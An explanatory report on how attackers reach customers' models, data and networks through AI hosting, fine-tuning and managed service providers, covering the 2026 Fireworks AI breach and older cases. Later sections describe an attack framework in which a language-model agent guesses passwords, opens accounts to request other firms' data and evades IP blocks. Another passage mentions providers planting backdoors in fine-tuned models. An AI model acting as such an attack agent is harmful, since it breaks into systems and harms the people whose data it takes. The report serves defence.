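# Security of AI hosting and fine-tuning providers as routes into customers' models and data

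## What hosting and fine-tuning providers hold, and why attackers go through them

Most companies that build products on language models outsource some part of the work. Many use a hosting provider, which stores a customer's own model or an openly published one and runs it on machines the provider owns or rents. Others send data to a fine-tuning provider, which trains an existing model further on that data and returns or hosts the result. Managed service providers (MSPs), an older kind of outside firm, run customers' IT systems under contract, usually with administrative access. All three hold customers' models, data or administrative access, which an attacker who breaks into one provider can use to reach many organisations.

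### One request to a hosted model

Suppose an insurer wants a model to summarise claims. Its software sends the text of a claim (the prompt) to a hosting provider, along with an API key, which is a string of characters that identifies the insurer's account. The key is a type of credential, as are passwords, tokens, certificates and anything else that proves identity to a system. The provider checks the key, runs the prompt through the model, returns the output and bills the insurer by the amount of text.

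The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Running the model means multiplying the input by the weights, layer after layer, and anyone who has a copy of them can do this. That hardly matters if the insurer uses an open model, since anyone may download it, but if the insurer has uploaded its own model, the copy on the provider's disks is worth stealing.

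A provider that advertises zero data retention may still store full conversations, depending on which interface and settings the customer uses. Fireworks AI, a Californian company that hosts and fine-tunes open models, says in *Zero data retention* that prompts to open models and their outputs exist only in volatile memory while the request runs, though a cache may keep part of a prompt for several minutes. The company also logs metadata such as the number of tokens (word fragments). But its Responses API, an interface that keeps track of a conversation, stores prompts, answers and the tools the model called for up to 30 days unless the customer switches storage off, and its interface for large batches of requests needs a stored file. Whatever the setting, an intruder in the provider's systems may be able to read requests from memory while they run.

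The provider may also pass the request to another firm. DigitalOcean sends nothing back to the creators of the open models it serves, but it also offers OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's retention terms apply to those. Other firms that a provider uses to store or process its customers' data are called subprocessors, and the claim might leak from any of them.

The insurer's software also has to store its API key. Programmers commonly put keys in environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. If the insurer runs the software on someone else's platform, that platform stores the variables, including the keys to every other service the software uses.

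### One fine-tuning job

Suppose the insurer wants summaries in its own house style and has thousands of old claims with summaries written by its staff. At Together AI, another provider of this kind, the customer uploads the file, receives an identifier for it, and starts a job, specifying the file, the base model and the number of passes over the data. The training software compares the model's output with the staff's summaries and adjusts the model's numbers to bring the two closer. During training it also saves snapshots, called checkpoints, which Together AI lists for the customer to download as a full model or as an adapter.

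An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the provider applies on top of the base model. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each customised model is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and training only a correction to them. If one layer of the model turns its input x into Wx, where W is a matrix of weights, the adapted layer computes

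(W + BA)x

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Take a W of 8,192 by 8,192, which holds 67.1 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, or 131,072 numbers each. Training therefore adjusts 262,144 numbers instead of 67.1 million, a 256th part. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the provider can add the two together, but it can express only corrections built from 16 independent directions. B starts at zero, which means the model behaves exactly as before until training moves it.

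In Hu and colleagues' tests, the method matched or beat full fine-tuning. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes when they used rank 4 and adapted only some of the matrices. *BaLoRA* (2026) still builds on the same form.

Hu and colleagues calculate that storing a hundred adapted copies of GPT-3 takes about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. A host can therefore save money by keeping one base model in memory and swapping many customers' adapters in and out, which means those customers share a machine. An adapter is also small enough to copy out in seconds, and if the base model is public, a thief who has the adapter can reconstruct the whole customised model.

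Providers differ in what they keep after a fine-tuning job. According to Fireworks AI's *Secure Training*, the company's managed training service kept the uploaded dataset in Fireworks' storage until the customer deleted it, and kept checkpoints and logs for 30 days unless the customer asked for earlier deletion. Fireworks has since replaced managed training with an interface where the customer's own script reads the file and sends it in small tokenised batches. This means Fireworks no longer stores the file, but the customer's data still passes through its machines as tokens, and the 30-day rule for checkpoints and logs still applies. According to Oracle's *Data Handling in Generative AI*, the training file stays in the customer's own storage and the service keeps none of it after the job.

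Providers differ in whether customers can take their tuned models elsewhere. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, whose customers can use a tuned model only through OpenAI's interface, with Together AI, whose customers can download the adapter and run it anywhere. Even after a download, the provider still has its copy until someone deletes it.

Customers also give providers access to the places where they store models and data. A Together AI customer can supply an access token for Hugging Face, a site where developers store and publish models, so that a fine-tuning job can fetch a starting model or upload the finished one. Amazon's Bedrock service needs a role that can open the storage bucket holding the training data, according to AWS's *Model customization access and security*. Fireworks used to have customers open their buckets to it as well. Fireworks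 AI's *External GCS Bucket Integration* lists the same three Fireworks service accounts (identities that belong to software rather than to a person) for every customer to admit, so one set of accounts could open many customers' storage.

Fireworks narrowed this for some clouds by using short-lived tokens, each marked for a single customer's account, so that a token issued for one customer doesn't work for another. It kept the direct grant for Google's storage. The marking also probably helps little once an attacker controls the Fireworks identity that requests the tokens. The grants also remain after the product ends, and Fireworks tells customers that permissions they gave for managed training stay active until they remove them.

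### Who controls what

Fine-tuning and hosting are two of four arrangements that people often lump together as "third-party access". In the third, a managed service provider (MSP) works inside the customer's own systems. *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers* (2022), an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, notes that this work usually requires a trusted network connection and privileged access, which is the right to administer systems or read data beyond an ordinary user's permissions. In the fourth, a vendor receives customer data for some narrower purpose. OpenAI used the analytics firm Mixpanel in this way. By OpenAI's account, the data at risk in a security incident at Mixpanel included account holders' names, email addresses and approximate locations.

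| Arrangement | The customer controls | The outside firm controls |
|---|---|---|
| MSP administering systems | Which accounts the MSP has, and when to disable them | Its own staff, tools and connections, which can change the customer's systems |
| Host serving a model | What goes into prompts, which model to use, who has its API keys | The machines, memory and logs, and any weights the customer uploaded |
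| Fine-tuning provider | The choice of training data, and access to its own storage | The training software, the checkpoints, and sometimes the only copy of the result |
| Vendor with customer data | What it sends | Every copy after that |

One firm can fill several of these roles at once, and most of the larger AI platforms both host and fine-tune.

Several organizations have also tried to divide the security duties. Microsoft splits an AI system into platform, application and usage layers, and assigns each duty to whoever performs the task. Customers have the fewest duties when they buy finished software and the most when they build on rented machines. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, uses five layers and names exactly one responsible party for each component. Its platform layer includes the access controls that customers depend on. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1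 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers 18 areas of control for firms that train and distribute models.

Such a division would roughly require the provider to protect the insurer's storage key, and the insurer to decide how much the key opens and withdraw it when the work ends. Agreeing on that in advance prevents arguments after a breach, but it doesn't change what the key opens. If the insurer grants access to a whole bucket where one folder would do, an intruder at the provider gets the whole bucket, whatever the contract says about responsibility. NCSC's advisory also warns that customers can forget to disable an MSP's accounts when a contract ends, and the leftover Fireworks permissions are a newer case of the same problem.

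### Why attackers choose the provider

The blast radius of an account, key or supplier is everything an attacker can reach after taking it over. For the insurer's API key, that is the insurer's account. For an administrator's account at the provider, it may be every customer whose files or keys that administrator can open. Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. The company's funding announcement, *Fireworks Raises a $1.5 Billion Series D* (2026), reports traffic of over 40 trillion tokens a day, 95% of them from specialised models. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked those figures, but if they are roughly right, most of the traffic comes from customised models rather than public ones that a thief could download for free.

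Attackers also go through providers because their actions then look like the provider's ordinary business. If the insurer has given the provider access to its storage, a request from the provider's identity succeeds, and the access log records a permitted read. A stolen API key works the same way. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports a case that the security firm Wiz traced. Within 30 minutes of getting a company's key, someone tested it with a single query, then made between 14 and 120 calls a day, a volume few companies would notice. On the fourth day, about 800,000 calls arrived within 30 hours. This is called LLMjacking, running language models on someone else's account with stolen credentials, for use or resale. Because resellers pay for working keys, a thief can make money from a break-in without reading the customer's data.

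That market probably explains much of what happened in autumn 2026, when at least 14 AI development and hosting platforms reported incidents between October and early November, by Wiz's count. Public reports show that attackers repeatedly targeted environment variables, where the platforms kept customers' keys. Wiz found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to attribute all the incidents to one group. In summer 2026, an intruder at the model host Hugging Face also gained access to internal datasets and several credentials used by its services, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

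Broader statistics point the same way, but they are less precise than the headlines suggest. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found a third party involved in 48% of them, up from 30% a year earlier. But Verizon (2026) used 2025 data, which predates the autumn wave. "Third party" is also a broad term, which in the previous edition included suppliers, vendors, hosting partners and IT support, according to Tech.co's *Verizon Study*, so AI providers could account for a tiny share of these breaches.

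The older NCSC advisory warns that one vulnerable MSP can give attackers a way into many networks, "with globally cascading effects". But it expressly excludes cloud service providers, and most AI hosts are closer to those than to MSPs. A host that only answers prompts has no administrator account inside the insurer's network. The warning applies to AI hosts to the extent that customers have given them keys, so storage grants and environment variables matter more than the word "hosting" implies.

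### A breached provider, a dishonest provider, a hostile tenant

Concern about "the provider" can mean any of three dangers, and a defence against one can be useless against another.

In a breach, an outsider gains the access of a provider that is itself acting in good faith. In October 2026, attackers used an employee's credentials to breach Fireworks AI. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reports that they took some customers' weights and datasets. A provider's good habits help in such cases, because an intruder cannot copy datasets the provider has already deleted or use tokens that have expired.

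Those habits help much less if the provider itself is dishonest or an employee abuses their access. Either could keep prompts the provider promised to discard, copy a customer's weights, or return a fine-tuned model with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The customer relies mostly on the provider's word, plus whatever outside auditors have seen. Fireworks AI states that only a minimal subset of its staff can reach production systems and lists several independent certifications. These are real evidence, but an annual audit does not cover everything every administrator does each day. Even an honest provider's statements can be imprecise. Fireworks says on the same page that sensitive training data "never persists on our platform", but its page on training listed uploaded datasets among the things it retained. Confidential computing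 aims to reduce reliance on such promises by using hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that the machine's operator cannot ordinarily read it.

Some providers run the work of several customers, or tenants, on one platform. Fireworks AI, for instance, trains many customers' adapters on what it calls a shared pool. An attacker can join such a platform by opening an account, without stealing a password, and then look for a flaw in the software that separates tenants. That flaw could let the attacker read another tenant's data or take over the machine they share. Renting a dedicated machine keeps other tenants off it, but the provider still runs the machine. If an attacker breaks into the provider's own systems, customers who never shared a machine with the attacker may be exposed too.

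## How attackers move from a service provider into its customers

Most intrusions through a service provider follow the same four steps. The attacker gets into the provider, then takes over its administrators' credentials or the software they use to control customers' machines. Next, the attacker enters a customer's systems through a connection the customer already trusts, and finally steals data, demands a ransom or looks for a way into another organisation. The best-documented cases involve managed service providers (MSPs) and the companies that sell software to them.

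### The four steps as the customer sees them

Suppose the insurer also pays an MSP to run its office network. Step one happens entirely on the MSP's machines, where the insurer can't see it. The 2022 joint advisory on MSPs (AA22-131A), from the NCSC, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies, lists vulnerable devices, services exposed to the internet, password guessing and phishing as the usual ways in. Only the MSP can prevent this step, by installing updates and using multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity beyond the password. The insurer can require both in the contract, and can also require the MSP to report suspected breaches quickly.

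Next the attacker looks for whatever the MSP's technicians use to reach customers, often a remote monitoring and management (RMM) tool. A small program on each of the insurer's computers takes instructions from a server the MSP runs, so technicians can install software and change settings on hundreds of machines at once. An attacker who controls that server can do the same. The insurer still sees very little, perhaps some failed sign-ins on the MSP's accounts. If the MSP uses different administrator credentials for each customer, a stolen password gives access to one customer instead of all of them.

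The insurer's own logs are likely to record the attack only once the attacker enters its network from the managed service provider (MSP), and they will show a familiar account signing in over the usual connection. Only the details may look odd, such as a sign-in at three in the morning or to a payroll server that the MSP has no reason to use. The insurer can do most at this point because it controls access to its own network. It can confine the MSP to a separate part of the network, keep the MSP's accounts out of its administrator groups, and disable those accounts outside agreed hours.

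After that, the signs depend on what the attacker wants. Stealing files creates unusual outgoing traffic. A ransomware gang, which encrypts files and sells the key, tends to disable backups and security software first, and the insurer may notice only when documents stop opening. Backups that can't be reached from the network let the insurer rebuild, but they don't undo the theft of files.

### Cloud Hopper: espionage with valid passwords

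*Advanced Persistent Threat Activity Exploiting Managed Service Providers*, an October 2018 alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes spies who had been entering the networks of global managed service providers (MSPs) since May 2016. They wanted trade secrets and other confidential information, and their targets included American firms in IT, energy, healthcare, communications and manufacturing. The security industry calls the campaign Cloud Hopper and the group behind it APT10, but the alert uses neither name and gives no victim count or cost. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men as members of APT10 and said the group had compromised customers of one MSP in at least 12 countries. There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for the total damage, which is common with espionage because victims still have their files and may never learn who read them.

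The intruders used the MSPs' own credentials and everyday administrative tools. According to CISA, this let them move from an MSP into a customer's network and from a customer's network back into the MSP. They used a Windows copying tool to send file archives out of customers' networks through the MSP's, so that the theft looked like routine traffic between business partners. In other cases they copied files directly to outside machines.

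Antivirus software helps little against this, because the attacker doesn't need a malicious program. CISA mostly advises restricting the MSP's normal activity enough that abnormal activity stands out. The MSP should connect through a dedicated encrypted link that ends in an isolated zone outside the customer's internal network. Its accounts should reach only the systems it manages and should expire when the contract does. The customer should also record what normal behaviour looks like, so that departures from it can be spotted.

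Old logs also matter, because a warning can come long after an intrusion begins. The US government first warned of this activity in April 2017, about eleven months after it started. By then, a customer that kept logs for six months, the minimum in the later joint advisory, would have lost its records of the first five months. In its 2018 alert, CISA recommends storing logs centrally for a year, or two if possible, which would have covered the whole period.

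### Kaseya and SimpleHelp: ransomware through the management tool

In July 2021 the criminal group REvil exploited previously unknown flaws in Kaseya VSA, a remote monitoring and management tool popular with managed service providers. *A Qualitative Synthesis of Cyberattack Trends in Managed Service Providers* (Neupane, Shrestha and Sun, 2026) describes how the flaws gave the attackers administrator access to VSA servers without a valid login. They then used the tool's own automation to send the computers it managed ransomware that encrypted files and disabled recovery features. Kaseya estimated at the time that the attack had hit fewer than 60 of its direct customers but up to 1,500 businesses served by them. REvil demanded $70 million for a key that would decrypt all the victims' files.

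Unlike in Cloud Hopper, the attackers in the Kaseya incident didn't have to steal a password, because the flaws they used bypassed the login. An MSP with excellent password habits and MFA on every account could still pass ransomware to its customers. The MSP couldn't have installed a fix either. Researchers had reported the flaws to Kaseya privately, but the company hadn't released the patches when REvil attacked.

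A smaller attack in 2025 used the same step. *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers*, from the security firm Sophos, describes an intruder who took over an MSP's copy of SimpleHelp, another RMM tool. The intruder used it to collect device names, settings, user lists and network connections from several customers, then stole data and installed DragonForce ransomware, which its makers rent out to other criminals. By stealing the files first, the gang can threaten to publish them even if the victim restores everything from backup.

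Sophos has "medium confidence" that the intruder got in through SimpleHelp flaws made public in January 2025. If so, the MSP might well have prevented the attack by updating promptly, an option that did not exist in the Kaseya case. The first sign of the attack was a suspicious SimpleHelp installer that the MSP's genuine server had sent to a customer. That customer used Sophos's endpoint protection (software that watches individual computers for malicious behaviour) and its monitoring service, and the attack there failed. The intruder stole and encrypted data at the MSP and at the customers without the monitoring service.

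Sophos sells the product that it credits, and it doesn't name or count the other victims, so this is weak evidence of how well the product works in general. It does suggest that a customer can sometimes stop an attack that arrives through its provider, if it has defences the provider doesn't control. If the insurer had left its security monitoring to the MSP, an intruder in the MSP's systems might have been able to switch it off.

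An older case suggests that the speed of updating depends on who runs the server. *Why Managed Service Providers Are Now Ground Zero for Attacks* (Sivesind, 2026) summarises a threat report by ConnectWise, which makes the remote-access tool ScreenConnect. After two serious flaws in the tool became known, the cloud-hosted copies were secure within 48 hours, while attackers went on exploiting unpatched copies that MSPs ran themselves. The figures are ConnectWise's own, but they point to a real advantage of hosted services. One company can fix the software for many customers in two days, although the same concentration also gives an attacker many victims.

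### How typical these cases are

The study by Neupane, Shrestha and Sun, published in *Information* in April 2026, is one of few attempts to compare such incidents systematically. They searched academic databases, official advisories, company notices, threat reports and news for attacks on MSPs between 2020 and 2025, and found 345 records. They excluded 235 that were duplicates, general advice or attacks with no MSP involved. Of the remaining 110, they dropped 62 for lack of technical detail and 20 for lack of confirmed harm to smaller customers. From the 28 left, they chose 10 to cover a range of attack types. Two authors coded these independently and settled their differences by discussion, and the third reviewed the resulting categories.

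Nine of the ten incidents involved ransomware or extortion, and in all ten the harm spread to customers. The individual cases give some idea of scale:

| Provider | Date | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Südwestfalen IT, Germany | October 2023 | Outages in more than 70 municipalities |
| CTS, Britain | November 2023 | Disruption at an estimated 80 to 200 law firms |
| Tietoevry, Sweden | January 2024 | Payroll and personnel systems down at universities and government bodies |
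| Tigo Business, Paraguay | January 2024 | About 300 to 330 encrypted servers, more than 300 clients affected |

These numbers show what can happen after a provider is compromised, but not how often it happens. Neupane and colleagues included only cases in which several customers were harmed, so the 100% follows from their selection. Public reporting also favours ransomware over espionage, because a town hall losing its email is more likely to make the news than a secretly copied mailbox. The nine-in-ten figure may reflect what gets reported as much as what attackers do.

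The study also reports that attackers first got in through remote-access gateways or unpatched edge devices (machines between a company's network and the internet) in at least 40% of confirmed cases. That figure looks poorly supported, because the paper's table marks the way in as unconfirmed or unspecified for six of the ten incidents. For a seventh, Vertel, the table lists stolen credentials or remote access, but the text says the company never disclosed how the attackers entered. The table names a particular weakness without a caveat only for Kaseya and CTS. The paper discloses that two of its three authors worked for an IT services firm. It also says that nobody has yet tested the defences it recommends in practice.

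The paper's explanation for weak security at MSPs still seems plausible. MSP contracts usually promise a minimum uptime. Customers notice an outage at once but can't easily see whether the MSP has delayed an update, so MSPs have a reason to avoid taking systems down to patch them. The paper suggests contracts that allow emergency patching to override the uptime guarantee.

### Marks and Spencer: a call to the help desk

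The attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) in April 2025 also involved an outside firm, but the public record doesn't show a break-in at that firm. M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that the intruders had entered on 17 April by impersonating someone whose details they had, and that the entry involved a third party. M&S stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and estimated that the attack would reduce its operating profit by around £300 million, before insurance and savings.

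Press reports identified the third party as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which ran M&S's IT help desk. TCS said that none of its own systems or users had been compromised. Both claims could be true, because a help-desk worker doing their usual job could reset a password for a convincing caller and give the attacker a working account at M&S, without the attacker touching the help desk's own computers. M&S has confirmed the impersonation and the third party's involvement, but no public forensic report identifies who took the call or what they reset.

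The evidence for a link to DragonForce is somewhat stronger. Norman told the committee that M&S believed DragonForce was involved, and Sophos cites reports that a group called Scattered Spider had used DragonForce against several large retailers in Britain and the United States. The M&S and SimpleHelp attacks therefore share only their final step, because the criminals persuaded somebody to let them into M&S but took over a management server in the SimpleHelp attack.

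A customer in M&S's position might see a password reset that the employee never asked for, or a new phone registered for MFA, followed by a sign-in from an unfamiliar place. The obvious defence is for the help desk to call the employee back on a number already on file and to require a manager's approval before resetting an administrator's account. Neupane and colleagues recommend training against "helpdesk spoofing", by which they mean a caller pretending to be the MSP's technician and talking an employee into granting access. Companies that outsource a help desk have to prepare for this as well as for callers who pretend to be employees.

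### Storm-0940: one application trusted by thousands

In October 2026 attackers used a backup application, ConnectWise Cloud Backup, to try to enter the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. The application copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. A customer's administrator approves it once, and from then on it can access the data with its own credential, without an employee entering a password or confirming the sign-in on a phone. The product serves thousands of customers through shared application identities, so anyone who holds the credentials for those identities can request access to the data of any customer that has approved the application.

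Microsoft attributes the theft of those credentials to Storm-0940, its name for a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026). ConnectWise disclosed the unauthorised access on 16 October and suspended the service, but it hadn't explained how the attackers first got the credentials. Customers who had approved the application had in effect granted the same kind of access as the Fireworks customers who let a shared set of service accounts into their storage.

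Microsoft's figure of more than 2,250 counts organisations where the hackers tried to sign in, though the headline of Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) describes them as companies breached. Microsoft said most of the targeting failed but didn't say how many customers the group had compromised, as The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* notes. Microsoft also cautioned that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that anyone read or took data. The Infobae article also reports that Huntress, a security firm that spotted the activity early, saw access involving nearly 1,000 corporate accounts and confirmed unauthorised entry in 162. So 162 is probably the best available minimum for organisations entered, and there is no good figure for data stolen.

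The widely repeated rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute has been attributed to two different sets of sign-ins. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* ties that peak to a separate password-guessing campaign between 10 and 14 October. The campaign targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations and produced more than 151,000 failures and, as far as Microsoft could see, no successes. Microsoft also gives the same rate for the sign-ins at ConnectWise's customers, and it is unclear which attribution is right. In either case, the password guessing was easy to notice and apparently failed, while the stolen application credentials let the group into customers that had made no mistake at the time.

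Once inside, the intruders changed the credentials of other applications and tried to alter the permissions of powerful accounts. If an attacker adds a credential to the insurer's payroll application, for example, replacing ConnectWise's credentials does not remove it, so the insurer has to look for every change made after the first suspicious sign-in. Microsoft advised affected organisations to save their logs before changing anything.

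### Automated attacks on software vendors

Storm-0940 used ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The operator supplies a target and a goal, one language-model agent chooses the next step, and other agents carry it out and report back. ARTEX appeared in July 2026, and by November Microsoft had seen several state-backed and criminal groups using it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework to their arsenal* (2026).

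IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) summarises Wiz's October report that the group appeared to be trying other vendors too. Throughout October, an attacker running the ARTEX agent targeted the login pages and identity systems of several IT and software companies. The agent read the code and documentation exposed on their websites. It also guessed passwords, mainly those of software engineers, and tried the account-recovery pages. Where a site let anyone register, the agent opened an account and immediately requested another company's data. When defenders blocked its internet address, it switched to a new one within minutes.

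Most of these attempts failed, and Wiz found no new technique among them. It is concerned about persistence, because an agent can keep trying to break in for a day at a time and needs only one weak page to succeed. The vendors in this case had a fair chance of noticing the attempts. Help Net Security reports that Britain's NCSC concluded such tools "trade stealth for speed", which makes them easier to detect, though future versions may be harder to detect.

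The link to Storm-0940 is less certain than at ConnectWise. IntelFusions describes an overlap in infrastructure, tools and methods. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, a later Wiz report, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) call the activity an attempt by Storm-0940 to compromise software supply chains. But they warn that ARTEX activity comes from several unrelated operators and shouldn't be treated as one campaign. The code is public and has at least hundreds of modified copies, so finding it does little to identify who used it against these vendors or against the AI platforms attacked in the same month.

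Attackers had already used ordinary cloud software vendors to reach customers, though seldom. TechRadar's *How much do you trust your cloud?* reports that the security firm CrowdStrike had seen at least two cases since 2023 in which a group called Murky Panda broke into a cloud software company through unknown flaws. The group studied how the company's software connected to its customers, then used those connections to reach them. Of the older cases, these most closely resemble an attack through an AI host. CrowdStrike reasonably called the method rare, but the ConnectWise attack alone targeted more than 2,250 organisations within days.

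### What the joint advisory would have stopped

AA22-131A predates most of these attacks. Its measures still cover much of the ground, though none of them would have interrupted every case.

| Measure | Where it would probably have helped | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| MFA on every MSP account that reaches a customer | Cloud Hopper, whose intruders used valid credentials | Kaseya's flaws bypassed the login, and ConnectWise's application has no person to ask for a second proof |
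| Different administrator credentials for each customer | Cloud Hopper; applied to software, the same rule would have limited the ConnectWise attack | An attacker who controls an RMM server still reaches every machine it manages |
| Provider access only to the systems it manages | Cloud Hopper, and ConnectWise if customers could grant narrower permissions | An RMM tool needs broad rights on those systems to do its job |
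| A dedicated connection, separate from the rest of the network | Cloud Hopper | A cloud application goes straight to the customer's cloud data |
| Prompt updates | The SimpleHelp attack, if Sophos is right about the way in | Kaseya had not yet released a fix |
| Isolated, tested backups | Recovery after Kaseya and SimpleHelp | Backups don't undo theft |
| Logs that include the provider's activity | Cloud Hopper, and finding altered accounts after ConnectWise | Somebody has to read them in time |

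The M&S attack doesn't fit this list well. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn organisations to check how MFA behaves when a user registers again, which is roughly what a help desk arranges for someone with a new phone. But the warning concerns software settings, and a strict setting doesn't help if staff are allowed to override it for a persuasive caller.

The advisory also recommends contracts that specify who handles detection and response, and how and when the provider must report an incident. A notice clause would have helped ConnectWise's customers only if notice came very quickly, because in several cases Storm-0940 gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CISA's 2018 alert recommends checking membership of administrator groups at least weekly, with automated monitoring optional. Weekly checks made sense against spies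 who stayed for months, but they are too slow for an attack that takes a few hours, which calls for automated monitoring and limits the customer has already set.

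## The Fireworks AI breach of October 2026 and what it exposed at Uber, Cursor and Notion

Attackers got into Fireworks AI twice in October 2026, first with the company's internal credentials and then through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. Three customers have since traced thefts of their data to Fireworks: the ride-hailing company Uber; Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent; and Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents. Fireworks had keys to these companies' storage and copies of their files, which was enough for the attackers to steal the data. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it also had administrator accounts inside their networks, as a managed service provider would.

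### The two intrusions

Fireworks discovered the misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October and told affected customers between 7 and 9 October, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. The company said in a bulletin on 9 October that someone had read environment variables used in evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts.

An evaluation job scores a model's answers, often as part of fine-tuning. Suppose the insurer wants to reward summaries that mention the amount claimed. It writes a small program, called an evaluator, that reads each summary and returns a score. The evaluator may also send the summary to a larger model at another company for a second assessment, which requires an API key. Fireworks AI tells customers to keep such keys in its secret store, refer to them by environment variable name, and never write them into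 evaluator code or datasets. This advice is sound because people copy and share code, but it also put many customers' keys to other services in one place, where an intruder with the right internal credentials could read them.

In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data, personal information or inference traffic (the requests that customers send to running models). TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes both that bulletin and the update of 9 November, by which time Fireworks had found that the attackers reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and "incomplete models". The account data included the names and descriptions of customers' files and models, as well as addresses, invoices, payment history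 and credit usage. Fireworks says it stored no card numbers (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*), although some reports describe the account data as payment information.

The first bulletin may have been accurate, since it described what Fireworks had found after three days. The company then brought in Unit 42, the investigations team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, to look further. But a customer that took "no evidence" to mean "no theft" could have gone a month without checking its datasets, so it's safer to treat a first bulletin as the minimum extent of a breach.

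It is also unclear what Fireworks means by "incomplete". If the attackers took a checkpoint from a nearly finished training run, they have a model that works almost as well as the final one. If they got only some of the files that make up a large model, they probably can't run it, because the input has to pass through every layer.

The second intrusion came while Fireworks was still investigating the first. On 23 October, a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines had a security incident. The next day, attackers used that provider to reach the machines and run a program on them, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks says it detected the intrusion the same day. According to UNN, Bloomberg reported that the attackers accessed tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

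This time Fireworks was itself the customer of a breached provider. Even a company that had vetted Fireworks carefully might not have asked who hosted Fireworks' development machines, or whether customer data ended up on them. Programmers use such machines for experiments, and firms often protect them less strictly than the servers that handle customers' requests.

After the first intrusion, Fireworks replaced credentials and service accounts, removed unneeded elevated privileges, and made it harder to create unauthorised credentials, according to Cybernews. These steps suggest that some accounts had more access than their work required. They may also mean that the intruders could issue themselves new credentials, though Fireworks hasn't said so.

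### Uber: valid credentials and silent alerts

Uber's notice to Iowa's attorney general, quoted by ITPro, gives the most detailed public account of what Uber lost. On 7 October the attackers used Fireworks' credentials to open a cloud storage environment. They took images of driving licences and text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber had set up the environment "specifically to enable the service provider's work", but hasn't said what that work was. The images and extracted text suggest, though this is a guess, that Fireworks was running a model that read licences or fine-tuning one to do so.

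The storage had alerts switched on, but none of them fired. Uber says this was because the attackers used valid credentials and "data flows enabled by the compromise on the service provider's system". Alerts for unknown accounts or sign-ins from unfamiliar countries would have missed requests that apparently arrived by Fireworks' usual route. An alert on the amount of data read might have worked better if the attackers read much more than Fireworks normally did. Uber hasn't said how fast the attackers copied the files or what its alerts measured.

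7 October was the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and started containing it, so at least one credential that opened Uber's storage still worked after containment began. Fireworks may have missed that credential at first, or the attackers may have obtained another.

Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, two days after the theft, and Uber cut the data connections the same day. Fireworks' bulletin, also issued that day, reported no evidence of access to personal information. That is consistent with the notice to Uber if the bulletin covered only Fireworks' own platform, or if nobody yet knew which of Uber's files the attackers had opened. Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* reports that Uber established on 13 October that the files included drivers' personal information. Uber's letter to drivers in California is dated 10 November, four weeks later.

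Uber says it hasn't identified any misuse of the data, and it offers drivers free credit monitoring. Drivers can't do much else, because a date of birth is permanent, unlike a stolen API key, which a company can replace in minutes.

Uber told Oregon's attorney general that it had notified 149,346 people altogether, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This is the most complete count of drivers available, as earlier totals covered only some states. Gil gets 7,870 by adding the figures for Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island. ITPro used filings from a different set of states, including Texas and Iowa, and arrived at a minimum of 16,236.

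Reports also disagree about where the licences were stored. *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor* (da Costa) and *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* (Whittaker) both describe them as stored with Fireworks. But in the Iowa notice, Uber's lawyers wrote that the environment came under Uber's own security processes and that its Cloud Security team oversaw it. That account is more specific and comes from the company itself, so Uber probably controlled the storage and Fireworks had a credential to it. If so, Uber could have decided how many licences to put there, how long to leave them, and what the credential gave access to, without any change at Fireworks.

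### Cursor: from a storage key to a tampered extension

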